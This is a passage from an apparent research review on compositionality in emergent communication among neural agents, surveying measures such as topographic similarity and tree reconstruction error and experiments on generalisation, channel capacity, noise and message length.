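Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, tested the measures on codes whose structure they knew. They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is just the overlap of the meanings of its parts, as "blue circle" means the things that are both blue and circles. "Biggest apple" doesn't work this way, because whether an object is the biggest depends on what it is compared with.

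They wrote nine codes for items that combined 25 colours and 25 shapes. One was trivially compositional and two were not compositional at all, with messages chosen at random. The other six were compositional in less simple ways:

- The order-sensitive code used the same symbols for colours and shapes, like Code A.
- The negation code had no word for circle and called it "not box".
- The context-sensitive code mentioned only the attributes that the receiver needed.
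- The entangled code numbered the colours and shapes and sent their difference and their sum, so both symbols depended on both attributes.
- The rotated code was similar to the entangled one but without wrapping large numbers round to zero.
- The diagonal code was modelled on phrases such as "low brightness", in which one word names a property and the other its intensity.

The seven measures included the five above, success on unseen combinations, and conflict count, which is how often a symbol in a given position appears without its usual meaning. Almost all gave high scores to the trivially compositional code and low scores to the two random ones. Most did badly on the other six codes, detecting at most the simplest forms of non-trivial compositionality, such as negation and order-sensitivity. Only tree reconstruction error classified all nine codes correctly.

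The result depends on the rule for combining parts. Addition worked about as well as the main rule, which multiplied each part by a learned matrix before adding. A small neural network was too flexible and gave low errors even to the random codes, as Andreas's proof suggests it could. The test also left out synonyms and free word order, which raise the error in Codes D and E. So although tree reconstruction error was the best measure on these nine codes, it may not be the best for codes that agents invent.

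Researchers also disagree about which codes count as compositional. Korbak and colleagues call a code compositional if some function of the parts produces the whole message, even if no single symbol has a meaning of its own. Bailey and colleagues call this definition unconventional. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), the source of the entangled code, uses a narrower notion, naïve compositionality, which requires that someone who knows the symbols for the parts can put them together to describe any combination. By that standard, the entangled code should score low.

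### Translating the code into human concepts

A score doesn't show what any symbol means. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, propose a measure that also produces a dictionary. In their version of the referential game, the sender sees several images, some of them marked as targets by a rule such as "red triangle", and the receiver must find all the targets. After training, the researchers count how often each symbol appears in messages about each concept. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of symbols and concepts with the highest total count, and the score is:

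score = total count of matched pairs / Σ max(symbols in the message, concepts in the rule)

Code C would score 1. Codes A and B would both score 0.5 if each symbol is counted once per message. The measure ignores position, so it can't distinguish a perfect positional code from a jumbled one.

The dictionary helps explain why a code falls short. In one game with 17 concepts, the sender used only 11 symbols, and the algorithm matched 10 of them to concepts. The method also measures how often a symbol covers several concepts, and it counts the unmatched symbols and the unmatched concepts.

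Concept-Best-Matching can disagree with topographic similarity. In a game where every rule named one of 50 concepts, agents trained with Gumbel-softmax used only 18 symbols, and their code scored 0.45 for topographic similarity and 0.38 for Concept-Best-Matching. Agents that sent rounded vectors used 50 symbols and scored 0.07 for topographic similarity and 0.73 for Concept-Best-Matching. They were also more accurate at the game, at 92% against 86%. Topographic similarity was higher for the code with far too few words, although the dictionary shows that the other pair had a word for almost every concept.

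None of the codes scored above 0.73, and Carmeli and colleagues conclude that none came close to the compositionality of natural language. Their method requires correct descriptions of the data, and it penalizes useful synonyms because it assumes a one-to-one match between words and concepts. Boldt and Mortensen avoid this assumption by counting the basic meanings that each recurring unit of a code expresses. In the invented codes they studied, the average tended towards one, which suggests a fair degree of compositionality. *CtD* (2026) reports five measures, including Concept-Best-Matching and both disentanglement scores.

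### Photographs have no agreed list of attributes

All of these scores depend on how the researcher describes the items. Suppose the researcher describes the four items by shape and "matching" instead of by colour and shape, where red squares and blue circles match and the other two items don't. Code A then becomes the jumbled code, and Code B becomes a perfect positional code. Code B's first symbol gives the matching and its second gives the shape, so it scores 1 for both topographic similarity and position.

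Few people would choose "matching" as an attribute of coloured shapes. But a photograph has no single correct description, so a low compositionality score could mean that the code has no structure, or that its structure follows features the researcher didn't list.

Most of the measures are difficult to apply to images represented as vectors of continuous numbers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used only topographic similarity on such images because the disentanglement scores need separate attributes. Topographic similarity needs only a distance between images, which researchers usually calculate from the vectors of an existing image-recognition network. *Emergent Communication* did this for two collections of photographs and found that agents that became better at handling new images did not get higher scores. It also found no trend when it used the attribute labels that came with one of the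 collections, of celebrities' faces.

Bailey and colleagues suggest that one reason is the drift that Bouchacourt and Baroni observed in the agents' representations. They recommend measuring the distance between images in the agents' own representations instead. This would fit the measure to whatever the agents distinguish, but it would remove the check on whether they distinguish anything sensible. A sender that represented photographs by brightness and gave similar messages to equally bright ones would score highly. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a link between topographic similarity and how closely the agents agree with each other, which raises the same concern.

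### Should everyone use the same two measures?

Of the 35 studies compared in Bailey and colleagues' 2026 survey, 26 used topographic similarity and 26 tested generalisation, which is success on unseen combinations of attributes. They recommend that researchers adopt these two as the standard measures, mainly because only these two have proved usable when nobody knows which concepts the items contain, and because results are easier to compare if everyone reports the same measures. Tree reconstruction error is more reliable when researchers know how the items are built, but they will rarely know this in future experiments with realistic images.

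The survey acknowledges the problem with synonyms and word order, and proposes expanding topographic similarity into a family of measures that use different distances. For example, Jaccard similarity compares the sets of symbols in two messages and ignores their order. Using it would raise Code E's score from 0.5 to 1, but lower Code A's from 1 to 0, because Code A's messages for red circle and blue square contain the same symbols. A researcher would have to know whether order matters in a code before choosing a distance. Reporting the highest score from several distances could make a code look more compositional than it is.

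Even with a shared standard, scores would not be comparable across experiments, because topographic similarity falls as the number of possible messages grows. Topographic similarity also measures only the sender's messages, whereas generalisation depends on the receiver too. Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no correlation between their three compositionality scores and success on unseen combinations, so a researcher who reports both recommended measures, a compositionality score and a test of generalisation, may find that one is high and the other low.

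## Whether compositional codes generalise better

A low compositionality score might not matter if the agents could still describe things they had never seen. Researchers usually check this with a held-out-combination test, in which they train the agents on some of the possible items and measure their success on the rest. The training items include every attribute value but not every combination. For example, the agents might train on blue triangles and red circles and see a blue circle only in the test. The sender then has to write a message for an unfamiliar item, and the receiver has to interpret it correctly.

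As with the table of coloured shapes, the known messages should determine the new one if the code is compositional but give no clue to it if the code is holistic. Lazaridou and Baroni noted in 2020 that researchers cared about compositionality largely because they thought a code needed it to generalise at scale. Some treated success on the test as proof of a compositional code. But a code can follow a strict rule without being compositional in the sense that the usual scores detect. The entangled code of differences and sums is an example, and a receiver that had learned its rule could decode any combination.

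### Larger worlds

Chaabouni and colleagues ran the test on a large scale in 2020, in the paper that introduced the two disentanglement scores. They used a reconstruction game in worlds of 25 to 10,000 items, built from two to four attributes. The agents trained on 90% of the items and were tested on the other 10%. The researchers usually ran each setting ten times and kept only the runs that reached 99.9% training accuracy.

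Success on unseen combinations rose steeply with the number of items in the agents' world (ρ = 0.86). With two attributes of ten values each, the agents got none of the unseen combinations right, even when the researchers shrank the networks to make memorising harder. Generalisation appeared in worlds of 625 items or more, and with 10,000 items it was often close to perfect. It made no significant difference whether a world was large because it had more attributes or because each attribute had more values.

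A larger world also has more training examples, so the researchers ran another test with the number of examples fixed. They drew 10,000 items from two-attribute worlds of different sizes and again trained on 90% of them. The third column below shows how many values of the other attribute each value was paired with in training, on average.

| Values per attribute | Possible items | Partners per value | Success on unseen combinations |
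|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 | 19,600 | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 45 | 22.8% |

Chaabouni and colleagues attribute the difference to density, the share of possible items the agents saw. Density can't be the whole explanation, because agents in the ten-by-ten world trained on 90% of the items and still failed. The number of shapes paired with each colour in training fits all four results. A network trained on blue with nine shapes can memorise nine pairs, but one trained on blue with 90 shapes does better by treating colour and shape separately. In a 2026 simulation of successive learners, De Ponte et al. also found that learners tended to memorise whole combinations they encountered often.

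Many earlier reports that agents could not generalise came from very small worlds, so they are poor evidence about what neural networks can do. Similarly, outside emergent communication, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reported in 2025 that standard networks learn to handle new combinations simply with more data and larger models, provided the training examples cover the range of tasks well enough.

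### Near-perfect accuracy with low scores

Chaabouni and colleagues checked whether more compositional codes generalised better. They found a significant correlation between any of their three compositionality scores and success on unseen combinations in only 4 of 141 settings (p < 0.01), about as many as chance would produce. In one setting with 10,000 items, codes that scored above 98% on unseen combinations had positional scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

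The count of 4 in 141 is weaker evidence than it looks. With ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to pass that threshold, so the researchers would usually have missed a moderate correlation. In the largest worlds, many runs were also near maximum accuracy, which left little variation for a score to predict. The individual codes are stronger evidence, since some with very low scores generalised almost perfectly.

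High positional scores did go with generalisation. Of the codes scoring above 0.5 on this measure, 90% reached at least 80% accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 50% for the bag-of-symbols score and only 11% for topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that positional compositionality is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. The figure for topographic similarity may be low because that score tends to be highest when there are few possible messages, and the researchers could use such small channels only in small worlds, where codes rarely generalised.

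To see how a code could generalise with a low score, they examined two codes for items with two attributes of 100 values each. Messages had three symbols, and both codes passed 99% on unseen combinations. One had a positional score of 0.70 and the other 0.05. The researchers scrambled one position at a time by shuffling its symbols among the messages, then counted how often the receiver still got each attribute right:

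| Scrambled position | Score of 0.70: first / second attribute | Score of 0.05: first / second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89% / 69% | 31% / 18% |
| Second | 100% / 3% | 30% / 25% |
| Third | 1% / 100% | 15% / 20% |

In the code that scored 0.70, the third position mostly gives the first attribute and the second position mostly gives the second. These positions use only 98 and 96 different symbols for 100 values, so a few symbols are ambiguous, and the first position helps show which value the sender means. In the code that scored 0.05, every position carries some information about both attributes, and the researchers could not work out the rule. The receiver still learned enough of it to interpret new messages.

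### Whether the receiver understands the parts

The scrambling experiment also showed that when part of a message was damaged, a receiver using the more orderly code could lose one attribute and still recover the other, whereas damage to any position in the entangled code ruined both.

Philosophers have raised the same issue about models of Lewis's game. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) uses the example of a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment, another signals the colour, and the receiver must name the outfit. The players learn by simple reinforcement and can reach a perfect code in which every signal has a clear meaning.

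Suppose the second sender then replaces "red" with an unfamiliar signal, "rouge". A receiver that understood "dress" would know from "dress, rouge" that the outfit was one of two. If the four outfits are equally common, identifying one takes 2 bits, and the garment supplies 1 of them. Half of the messages contain "rouge", so the receiver should lose half a bit on average. In Freeborn's simulation, the standard receiver lost almost one bit on average, because it got no information from "dress, rouge". LaCroix had already used this argument to show that such a receiver treats each pair of signals as a single long word, although the senders' messages are compositional.

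Freeborn traces the problem to the receiver's memory, which in the standard model records rewards only for complete pairs of signals. He proposes two alternatives:

- A "minimalist" receiver keeps a record for each single signal. After many successes, its record for "red" contains the red dress and the red suit equally often, and its record for "dress" contains the red dress and the blue dress equally often. Together they give the red dress half of the total weight, so a receiver that chose in proportion to the weights would be wrong half the time. A softmax that exaggerates the differences solves this.
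- A "generalist" receiver keeps records for single signals and for pairs. When it meets a new signal, it assumes that the signal is independent of the ones it knows, so "dress" keeps its meaning next to "rouge".

Both lost only about half a bit when the sender replaced "red". Freeborn accepts the objection that the receiver's final choice still depends on the whole message, but argues that what matters is whether the receiver uses the parts in making that choice.

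The minimalist receiver is a very simple neural network, so the problem does not automatically apply to other neural receivers. They can learn from single symbols, but the game does not require them to. Winning with compositional messages therefore does not prove that the receiver interprets their parts, and researchers have to test this separately, for example by scrambling symbol positions.

Compositional codes show a clearer advantage when the receiver is new. Chaabouni and colleagues took pairs that had reached at least 80% accuracy on unseen combinations, froze the senders and trained new receivers from scratch. In the setting of the two codes above, new receivers learned codes with higher positional scores faster (ρ = 0.87) and generalised better with them (ρ = 0.80). Both correlations were weaker for receivers with a tenth as many hidden units (0.71 and 0.55) and for a different network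 that reads the whole message at once (0.35 and 0.50). The other two scores gave almost the same results. With messages of 12 symbols, most of the correlations with generalisation disappeared.

The original receivers had shown no such link between compositionality and generalisation, probably because each had co-adapted with its sender and grown used to the sender's irregularities, whereas a newcomer has to learn the finished code by itself. Later work supports the advantage for learners. According to a review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), researchers repeated a human language-learning experiment with small recurrent networks and GPT-3, and the models, like the people, learned and generalised better when the language was more compositional.

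### When the code suits the task

Codes that agents invent differ in many ways besides compositionality, so in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni wrote the messages by hand and trained only the receiver. Each item had two attributes with 31 possible values each. For an item with values 5 and 3, the message is 5 3 in the compositional code. In the entangled code it is 2 8, the difference and the sum, with numbers wrapping round at 31. The receiver needs both symbols of the entangled code to find either value. For example, adding them gives twice the first value.

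The receiver then had to report either the original values, their difference and sum, or two other mixtures of the values that matched neither code. A fifth of the items were held out for testing. The table shows results for the LSTM receiver, with learning speed measured in epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Receiver's task | Epochs needed: compositional / entangled | Success on unseen combinations: compositional / entangled |
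|---|---|---|
| Report the original values | 5.3 / 20.1 | 97% / 8% |
| Report the difference and sum | 20.1 / 5.5 | 6% / 97% |
| Report other mixtures | 30.0 / 26.6 | 0% / 0% |

The results for the first two tasks were nearly opposite. A code helped when each of its symbols directly gave one of the receiver's answers, whether or not the code was compositional. In another experiment, the receiver had to locate points inside a circle. One code gave the two coordinates, and the other gave the coordinates after rotating the grid by 45 degrees, so that each symbol depended on both original coordinates. The receiver learned both codes equally fast and located new points equally well, because a network's final layer can undo a rotation as easily as it can copy a number.

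Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that researchers should perhaps stop treating compositionality as a goal and aim directly for fast learning and generalisation. But compositionality can still matter in the games discussed here. In a reconstruction game with attribute vectors, the receiver reports the original values, and the compositional code did far better at that task in their experiments.

The entangled code's 8% seems to contradict Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment, in which an entangled code exceeded 99%. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers saw each value with about 25 partners instead of 90, and they had to learn a rule that a person had chosen, whereas the code that exceeded 99% came from a sender trained together with its receiver.

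Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, agree that compositionality has no value apart from a task, but add that the tasks people and animals face are not arbitrary. The same features of the world recur and matter for many purposes, so a language is more likely to have a word for water than a word for "water and the wind is blowing". This is a good reason to expect compositional codes to be useful across many tasks. A single referential game has only one task, however, so it provides no such pressure towards compositionality.

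### A harder test

Auersperger and Pecina also object to testing generalisation on a random 10% of the combinations. The agents still see every value in many contexts during training, and neural networks are known to do well on test items that resemble their training data. People can learn a word from one or two examples and then use it freely, which is more demanding.

They therefore repeated the reconstruction game with two attributes of 100 values each, but included the value 0 in only three training items, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). One test contained the other 196 items with a 0, and another used ordinary unseen combinations. They compared the standard networks of the 2020 study with networks that had attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant part of the input at each step. They ran each design 20 times.

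| | Standard networks | Networks with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unseen combinations | 91% | 98% |
| Unseen combinations with the rare value | 0% | 42% |
| Positional score | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Bag-of-symbols score | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The 42% is an average over very uneven runs. In most runs, accuracy was near zero, just under half or close to 100%, depending on whether the agents could communicate the rare value in neither attribute, one or both. When they failed, the receiver usually replaced 0 with the same wrong value every time.

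No run with low scores for both position and topographic similarity succeeded on the rare value, but many runs with fairly high scores failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient, the opposite of what Chaabouni and colleagues had concluded two years earlier. Both conclusions can be right, because they concern different tests. A network that has learned an entangled rule from thousands of examples may be able to apply it to ordinary new combinations, but not to a value it has seen only three times.

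"Necessary" is still a strong word for evidence from 40 runs in one setting. The design of the network may also have caused both the high compositionality scores and the success at generalising. When the researchers trained receivers alone on hand-written compositional messages, those with attention got 100% on the rare value and the standard ones only 44%. A standard network therefore struggles with rare values even when the code is perfectly compositional, so its failure in the game can't be due only to a less compositional code.

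### Variation or entanglement

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, question whether the codes with low scores lacked compositional structure. They argue that the usual scores measure regularity, meaning that a code always expresses the same thing in the same way, and so are lower for codes with kinds of variation that natural languages also have.

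Their agents played a reconstruction game with 15,625 simple sentences, each made of one of 25 subjects, one of 25 verbs and one of 25 objects. Messages had up to six symbols from a set of 26. The researchers held out a random test set and a harder one whose combinations were designed to be unlike those in training. They scored the codes for synonymy, homonymy, freedom of word order and entanglement, using the measures that Conklin later included in *Information Structure in Mappings*. The scores run from 0 (no variation) to 1 (the most possible).

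The agents averaged about 97.5% accuracy on the random test set and between 73% and 82% on the harder one, depending on the size of the network. The four scores averaged 0.50 to 0.69, compared with 0.03 for a perfectly regular code and 0.99 for a random one. Topographic similarity was only 0.14 to 0.21, though even the perfectly regular code scored just 0.62. Conklin and Smith examined the code with the freest word order among those from the smallest networks. The verb usually came at the start of the message, the subject in the middle and the object at the end, although the sender sometimes encoded a particular word differently.

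They also followed the codes through training. The more regular codes generalised better to the harder test set early on, but this link faded later. Their explanation is that a code needs some regularity to generalise, but that beyond a certain point more regularity makes no difference. This would account for why Chaabouni and colleagues, who compared codes only after the agents had mastered the training set, found no correlation.

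The argument is partly circular. Conklin and Smith count a code as compositional if it generalises, so their experiment cannot show that codes must be compositional to generalise. It does show that the codes have a good deal of structure that topographic similarity mostly misses. Boldt and Mortensen similarly found in 2025 no obvious link between topographic similarity and how many basic meanings each recurring unit of a code expressed. But the codes of Conklin and Smith's largest networks averaged 0.80 for entanglement, where 1 means that all three roles share the same positions, so their abstract goes too far in calling the codes "straightforwardly compositional".

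Natural variation also does not fully explain the gap between invented codes and human languages. In 2025, Gilberti and colleagues calculated topographic similarity for both in the same setting. Synonyms and irregular forms could in principle lower the human languages' scores too, but all but one of the invented codes scored below the human languages. The exception scored 0.507, which is within the human range.

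### A thousand photographs

Photographs are a much larger and more varied set of inputs than any table of attributes. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) trained agents on ImageNet (1.4 million photographs) and CelebA (200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces). The receiver had to find the target among up to 1,024 candidates, and with 1,024 a random guess would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Both agents saw the photographs through the same pretrained image network. Messages had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about 10¹³ different messages.

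Training became unstable at this scale. The agents reached 98.9% accuracy in training with 20 candidates, but with 1,024 the average fell to 76.0% and varied widely between runs. The researchers added a penalty, common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, that discourages sudden changes in the sender's behaviour. It compares the sender's current symbol probabilities, p, with the probabilities, q, from a slowly updated average of its past weights, usually using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). If q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a move to (0.37, 0.45, 0.18) gives a divergence of only 0.05, but a jump to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) gives 1.09. With the penalty, average accuracy in training rose to 98.3% with 1,024 candidates, and the runs differed much less.

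Training with more candidates also led to better results on new photographs, though large differences between codes can go unnoticed in an easy test. In a test with 16 candidates, every pair scored above 99.7%, however many candidates it had trained with. In a test with 1,024 candidates, agents that had trained with 64 scored 87.4%, those with 256 scored 93.3% and those with 1,024 scored 96.1%.

Topographic similarity did not reflect these differences. On the faces, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 89.0% as the number of training candidates increased from 16 to 1,024, while topographic similarity stayed between 0.29 and 0.32. Its correlation with accuracy on new images was 0.08 for the faces and 0.09 for ImageNet, neither significant. Basing the measure on the faces' 40 labelled attributes, such as glasses and blond hair, did not help, perhaps because the agents described features nobody had labelled,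 such as the shape of a forehead.

This result is less relevant to compositionality than the earlier ones, because generalisation here means success on new photographs, which need not contain new combinations of features. A code that sorted photographs into thousands of unrelated types could do well if each new photograph fell into a familiar type. The experiment is therefore good evidence that topographic similarity cannot replace a test on new images, but weak evidence about whether compositional codes handle new combinations better.

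As an alternative measure, the researchers froze the senders and trained new receivers on other tasks. When receivers had to identify the person in a photograph from the message alone, they were right 15.5% of the time with senders trained on 16 candidates and 44.0% with senders trained on 1,024. Scores on these tasks correlated above 0.90 with accuracy on new photographs. Some of this correlation is expected, since one of the tasks was a harder version of the original game, but identifying people is different enough to show that messages from senders trained on more candidates carried more information about the faces.

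Training many agents together did not reliably help. On the faces, accuracy on new photographs was 89.0% for a single pair, 91.1% for ten pairs that kept swapping partners and 90.7% for fifty pairs. On ImageNet, it fell slightly, from 96.1% for a single pair to 95.8% for ten and 95.3% for fifty. The compute used to train ten pairs together could instead train ten separate pairs, and the best of these scored 90.7% on faces and 97.6% on ImageNet. Populations did better when the weaker senders regularly imitated the strongest one. With fifty pairs, imitation raised accuracy to 92.8% on faces and 96.7% on ImageNet, though the ImageNet score was still below that of the best separate pair.

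A final test moved agents trained on ImageNet straight to the faces. Their average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.7%, far above chance but too low for a code that describes photographs in general. Two pairs whose accuracies on new ImageNet photographs were within 0.23 percentage points of each other scored 27.9% and 68.5% on the faces.

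## The size of the channel, the agents and the structure of the input

Compositional codes are a tiny minority of the codes that win the game, so whatever favours them has to come from conditions that researchers set before training, such as the size of the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has a symbol for every item, the sender can name each item separately. Such a code is holistic, because the receiver learns nothing about red circles from a symbol used only for red squares. A smaller vocabulary forces the sender to reuse symbols, but not to give them the same meaning each time.

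### Three channels for 64 objects

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used a game that has several turns, unlike the referential game. Its 64 objects combine four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent, A-bot, sees an object. The other, Q-bot, has a task, such as reporting the object's colour and shape. In each of two rounds, Q-bot sends one symbol and A-bot replies with another. Q-bot then names the two values, and both agents earn 1 if both values are right and lose 10 otherwise.

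The agents trained on 80% of the objects and got every training case right in all three settings. On the held-out objects, they did very differently:

| Symbols for Q-bot / A-bot | A-bot's memory | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 / 12 | kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 / 4 | erased after each round | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| Random guessing | | 6.25% | 43.75% |

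With 64 symbols, A-bot mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to name the whole object. For example, both 14 31 and 40 1 meant a red filled triangle. The agents had no agreed name for an object they had never seen.

A-bot had 12 symbols, enough for one per colour, shape and style, but it didn't use them that way. Q-bot gave the whole task in its first symbol, and A-bot's two replies together named one of the 16 possible pairs of values. Two replies from 12 symbols allow 144 combinations, more than enough for the 16 pairs. A symbol's meaning depended on the task and the round.

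In the third setting, A-bot had only four symbols and could not tell the first round from the second. Q-bot's symbols came to mean "colour?", "shape?" and "style?", and A-bot's symbol 1 always meant blue in reply to "colour?" and triangle in reply to "shape?".

These restrictions leave almost no other way to win. Suppose Q-bot always asks the same two questions for the same task. Two replies from four symbols allow 16 combinations, exactly the number of value pairs, so the replies cannot also carry information about the third attribute. With three question symbols and three pairs of attributes, each question has to be used for two tasks. A question used for both colour-and-shape and colour-and-style can then only be about colour. Holistic and compositional codes earned the same reward in the games with sixteen coloured shapes, but here only a compositional code can win with all 64 objects.

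Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and erased the memory at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The test was also small. The reported percentages are consistent with 78 cases, six tasks for each of 13 held-out objects, of which the best agents got 58 right. In most of their errors, A-bot gave the wrong value in reply to the right question.

### Bits and memory

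A channel can also be too narrow for a compositional code. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, give the example of five shapes in five colours. A holistic code needs 25 names, which fit into 5 bits. A compositional code needs 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour, but the agents have to remember only 10 entries instead of 25. Small networks should therefore tend to learn the compositional code, as long as the channel has room for it.

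They tested this in a reconstruction game with a million items, each described by six attributes with ten possible values. Messages were strings of 19 to 25 binary symbols. Giving each item a different message takes at least 20 bits, and a code that gives each attribute its own 4 bits takes 24. They also varied the size of the networks, from about 72,000 to 1.5 million parameters (adjustable weights) across the two agents, and trained each combination ten times.

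To measure structure, they divided the positions in the message among the attributes and calculated how much uncertainty about each attribute remained after reading its positions:

residual entropy = min over p of (1/N) Σᵢ H(Cᵢ | z[pᵢ]) / H(Cᵢ)

N is the number of attributes, Cᵢ is attribute i, and z[pᵢ] is the part of the message in the positions assigned to that attribute. The minimum is taken over all ways p of dividing the positions among the attributes. A score of 0 means that each attribute has its own positions, which determine it completely, and a score of 1 means that the positions carry no information about the attributes. Of the four-item codes used earlier to compare measures, Code A scores 0 and the jumbled Code B scores 0.5, because its second symbol determines the shape but its first carries no information about the colour. Several positions can be assigned to the same attribute,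 which is necessary in binary messages because one bit cannot distinguish ten values.

The results support the lower limits. No network solved the game with 20 bits or fewer. The smallest successful networks needed a channel wide enough for a compositional code, while larger ones succeeded with fewer bits, which required a less compositional code. With 24 bits, networks of every size above the minimum found a perfectly compositional code in at least one run, but small networks failed more often, and runs became reliable only above about 366,000 parameters.

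Resnick and colleagues also expected an upper limit on network size, beyond which networks would memorise the items instead of finding a regular code. One run with 971,400 parameters did this, scoring 100% on the training items and 0% on new combinations. But such runs were rare, and the researchers found no upper limit.

They suggest that the networks may have been too small to memorise a million items, or may lean towards compositional codes anyway. By their rough estimate, a lookup table needs about one parameter for each bit of each item's message, or 24 million per agent, far more than any of their networks had. They also ran the game with only 10,000 items and messages of up to 18 bits, for which a table would need about 180,000 parameters per agent. The largest networks had over 800,000 per agent, yet there was still no upper limit on network size, which favours the second explanation.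 Bailey and colleagues interpreted the result similarly in 2026. If agents that could memorise everything still develop a regular code, that code must sometimes be easier to learn.

### Noise that damages messages

Replacing old agents with new ones adds noise to learning. Kuciński, Korbak and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, asked whether noise alone could favour compositional codes. In their model, each symbol has a fixed chance of changing into a different one on its way to the receiver.

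If each symbol has a 10% chance of damage, a message in either Code A or Code B arrives intact 81% of the time. In Code A, a damaged symbol makes only one attribute wrong, so the receiver gets 0.2 attributes wrong per message on average. In Code B, damage to the second symbol turns "aa" (red square) into "ab" (blue circle), which makes both attributes wrong, so the average rises to 0.28.

Kuciński and colleagues prove this in general for messages that have one position per attribute and as many symbols as each attribute has values. Among codes that give every item its own message, the compositional codes, and only those, have the lowest expected loss, provided that the noise does not destroy the information in the symbols and that the loss grows with the number of wrong attributes. If only exact hits counted, Codes A and B would tie at 81%.

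Their experimental results were less clear-cut than the theorem. A sender saw pictures of objects in four shapes and four colours and sent two symbols from a vocabulary of five, and the receiver had to name the shape and the colour. Averaged over 100 runs per setting, topographic similarity was 0.79 without noise and 0.87 with 10% noise. Stronger noise lowered it again, and accuracy fell as noise increased. The best amount of noise depended on the vocabulary. With eight symbols, light noise did not help, and similarity peaked at 0.88 with 24% noise. With four symbols, the fewest that can give every item its own message, training was unstable and the benefit of noise was hard to detect.

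The score of 0.79 without noise may be more important, since a random one-to-one code would average at most 0.2. The receiver had one output for colour and another for shape, so the task already separated the two. When the researchers shuffled the labels so that each output stood for an arbitrary mixture of colour and shape, the agents developed codes that were compositional in terms of the new labels, not colour and shape. Noise therefore strengthened a preference already built into the task. It also did little for generalisation, since the messages for four combinations left out of training did not follow the pattern of the rest.

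### Longer messages or more symbols

A sender has more possible messages if its vocabulary is larger or its messages can be longer. Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) varied the maximum message length. The items were 463 everyday concepts, such as cat and sofa, described by 573 yes-or-no attributes, such as "has a tail". The receiver chose among five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The vocabulary had 100 symbols, too few to give each concept its own symbol.

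| | Up to 2 symbols | Up to 5 symbols | Up to 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct messages for 363 training concepts | 31 | 293 | 355 |
| Success on training concepts | 92.0% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Topographic similarity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Success on unseen concepts | 74.2% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Success on recombined objects, common attributes | 39.3% | 40.5% | 47.0% |
| Success on recombined objects, any attributes | 31.2% | 32.2% | 42.6% |

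Two symbols from a vocabulary of 100 allow 10,000 messages, but the agents used only 31, about one for every 12 concepts. They had little reason to use more, because an ideal receiver would still be right about 94% of the time if 31 messages divided the concepts evenly. Four random distractors seldom share the target's message. Lazaridou and colleagues compare this sharing of messages between concepts to Skyrms's partial pooling, and longer messages largely eliminated it.

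Unseen concepts mostly resembled familiar ones, as a mouse resembles a rat. The recombined objects were a harder test. Some, such as a mouse-like animal with wheels, had attributes drawn according to how common they were in training. Others, such as a square, red, furry, metallic thing, had attributes drawn with equal probability. The agents succeeded on these objects more often than chance, but at most about half as often as on the training concepts. When messages could have up to 10 symbols, 98% of those for unseen concepts were new, so the sender was not just reusing old names. The messages looked organized more by category than by attribute. For instance, the messages for 32% of the mammals began with the symbols 95 10, and those for 36% of the vehicles began with 68 95.

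The choice of distractors also affected which concepts shared a message. In another version, the researchers drew distractors according to how often things appear together in photograph captions, so a goat appeared with sheep and cows more often than with a bicycle. Training took longer, and the concepts that shared a message became less alike, their median similarity falling from 0.43 to 0.17 with up to five symbols. This makes sense because using one message for both goats and sheep causes confusion when they often appear together, while using one for goats and bicycles seldom does.

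Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, separated the effects of message length and vocabulary size. Their agents played a referential game with 47 distractors in training. The images showed a heart that varied in horizontal position, vertical position and rotation, with eight values each. Denamganaï and Walker reserved half of the values of each attribute, either every other value or the first half of the scale, and held out every image that combined two or more reserved values. They trained the agents with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, with five runs per setting. The table gives rank correlations, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

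| What increased | Topographic similarity: alternate values / first half | Success on unseen combinations: alternate values / first half |
|---|---|---|
| Length, 3 to 20 (vocabulary 9) | 0.65* / 0.63* | 0.77* / −0.23 |
| Length, 3 to 20 (vocabulary 20) | 0.46* / 0.50* | 0.87* / 0.26 |
| Vocabulary, 9 to 100 (length 10) | −0.18 / −0.64* | 0.51* / 0.18 |
| Vocabulary, 9 to 100 (length 20) | −0.35 / 0.00 | −0.13 / 0.13 |

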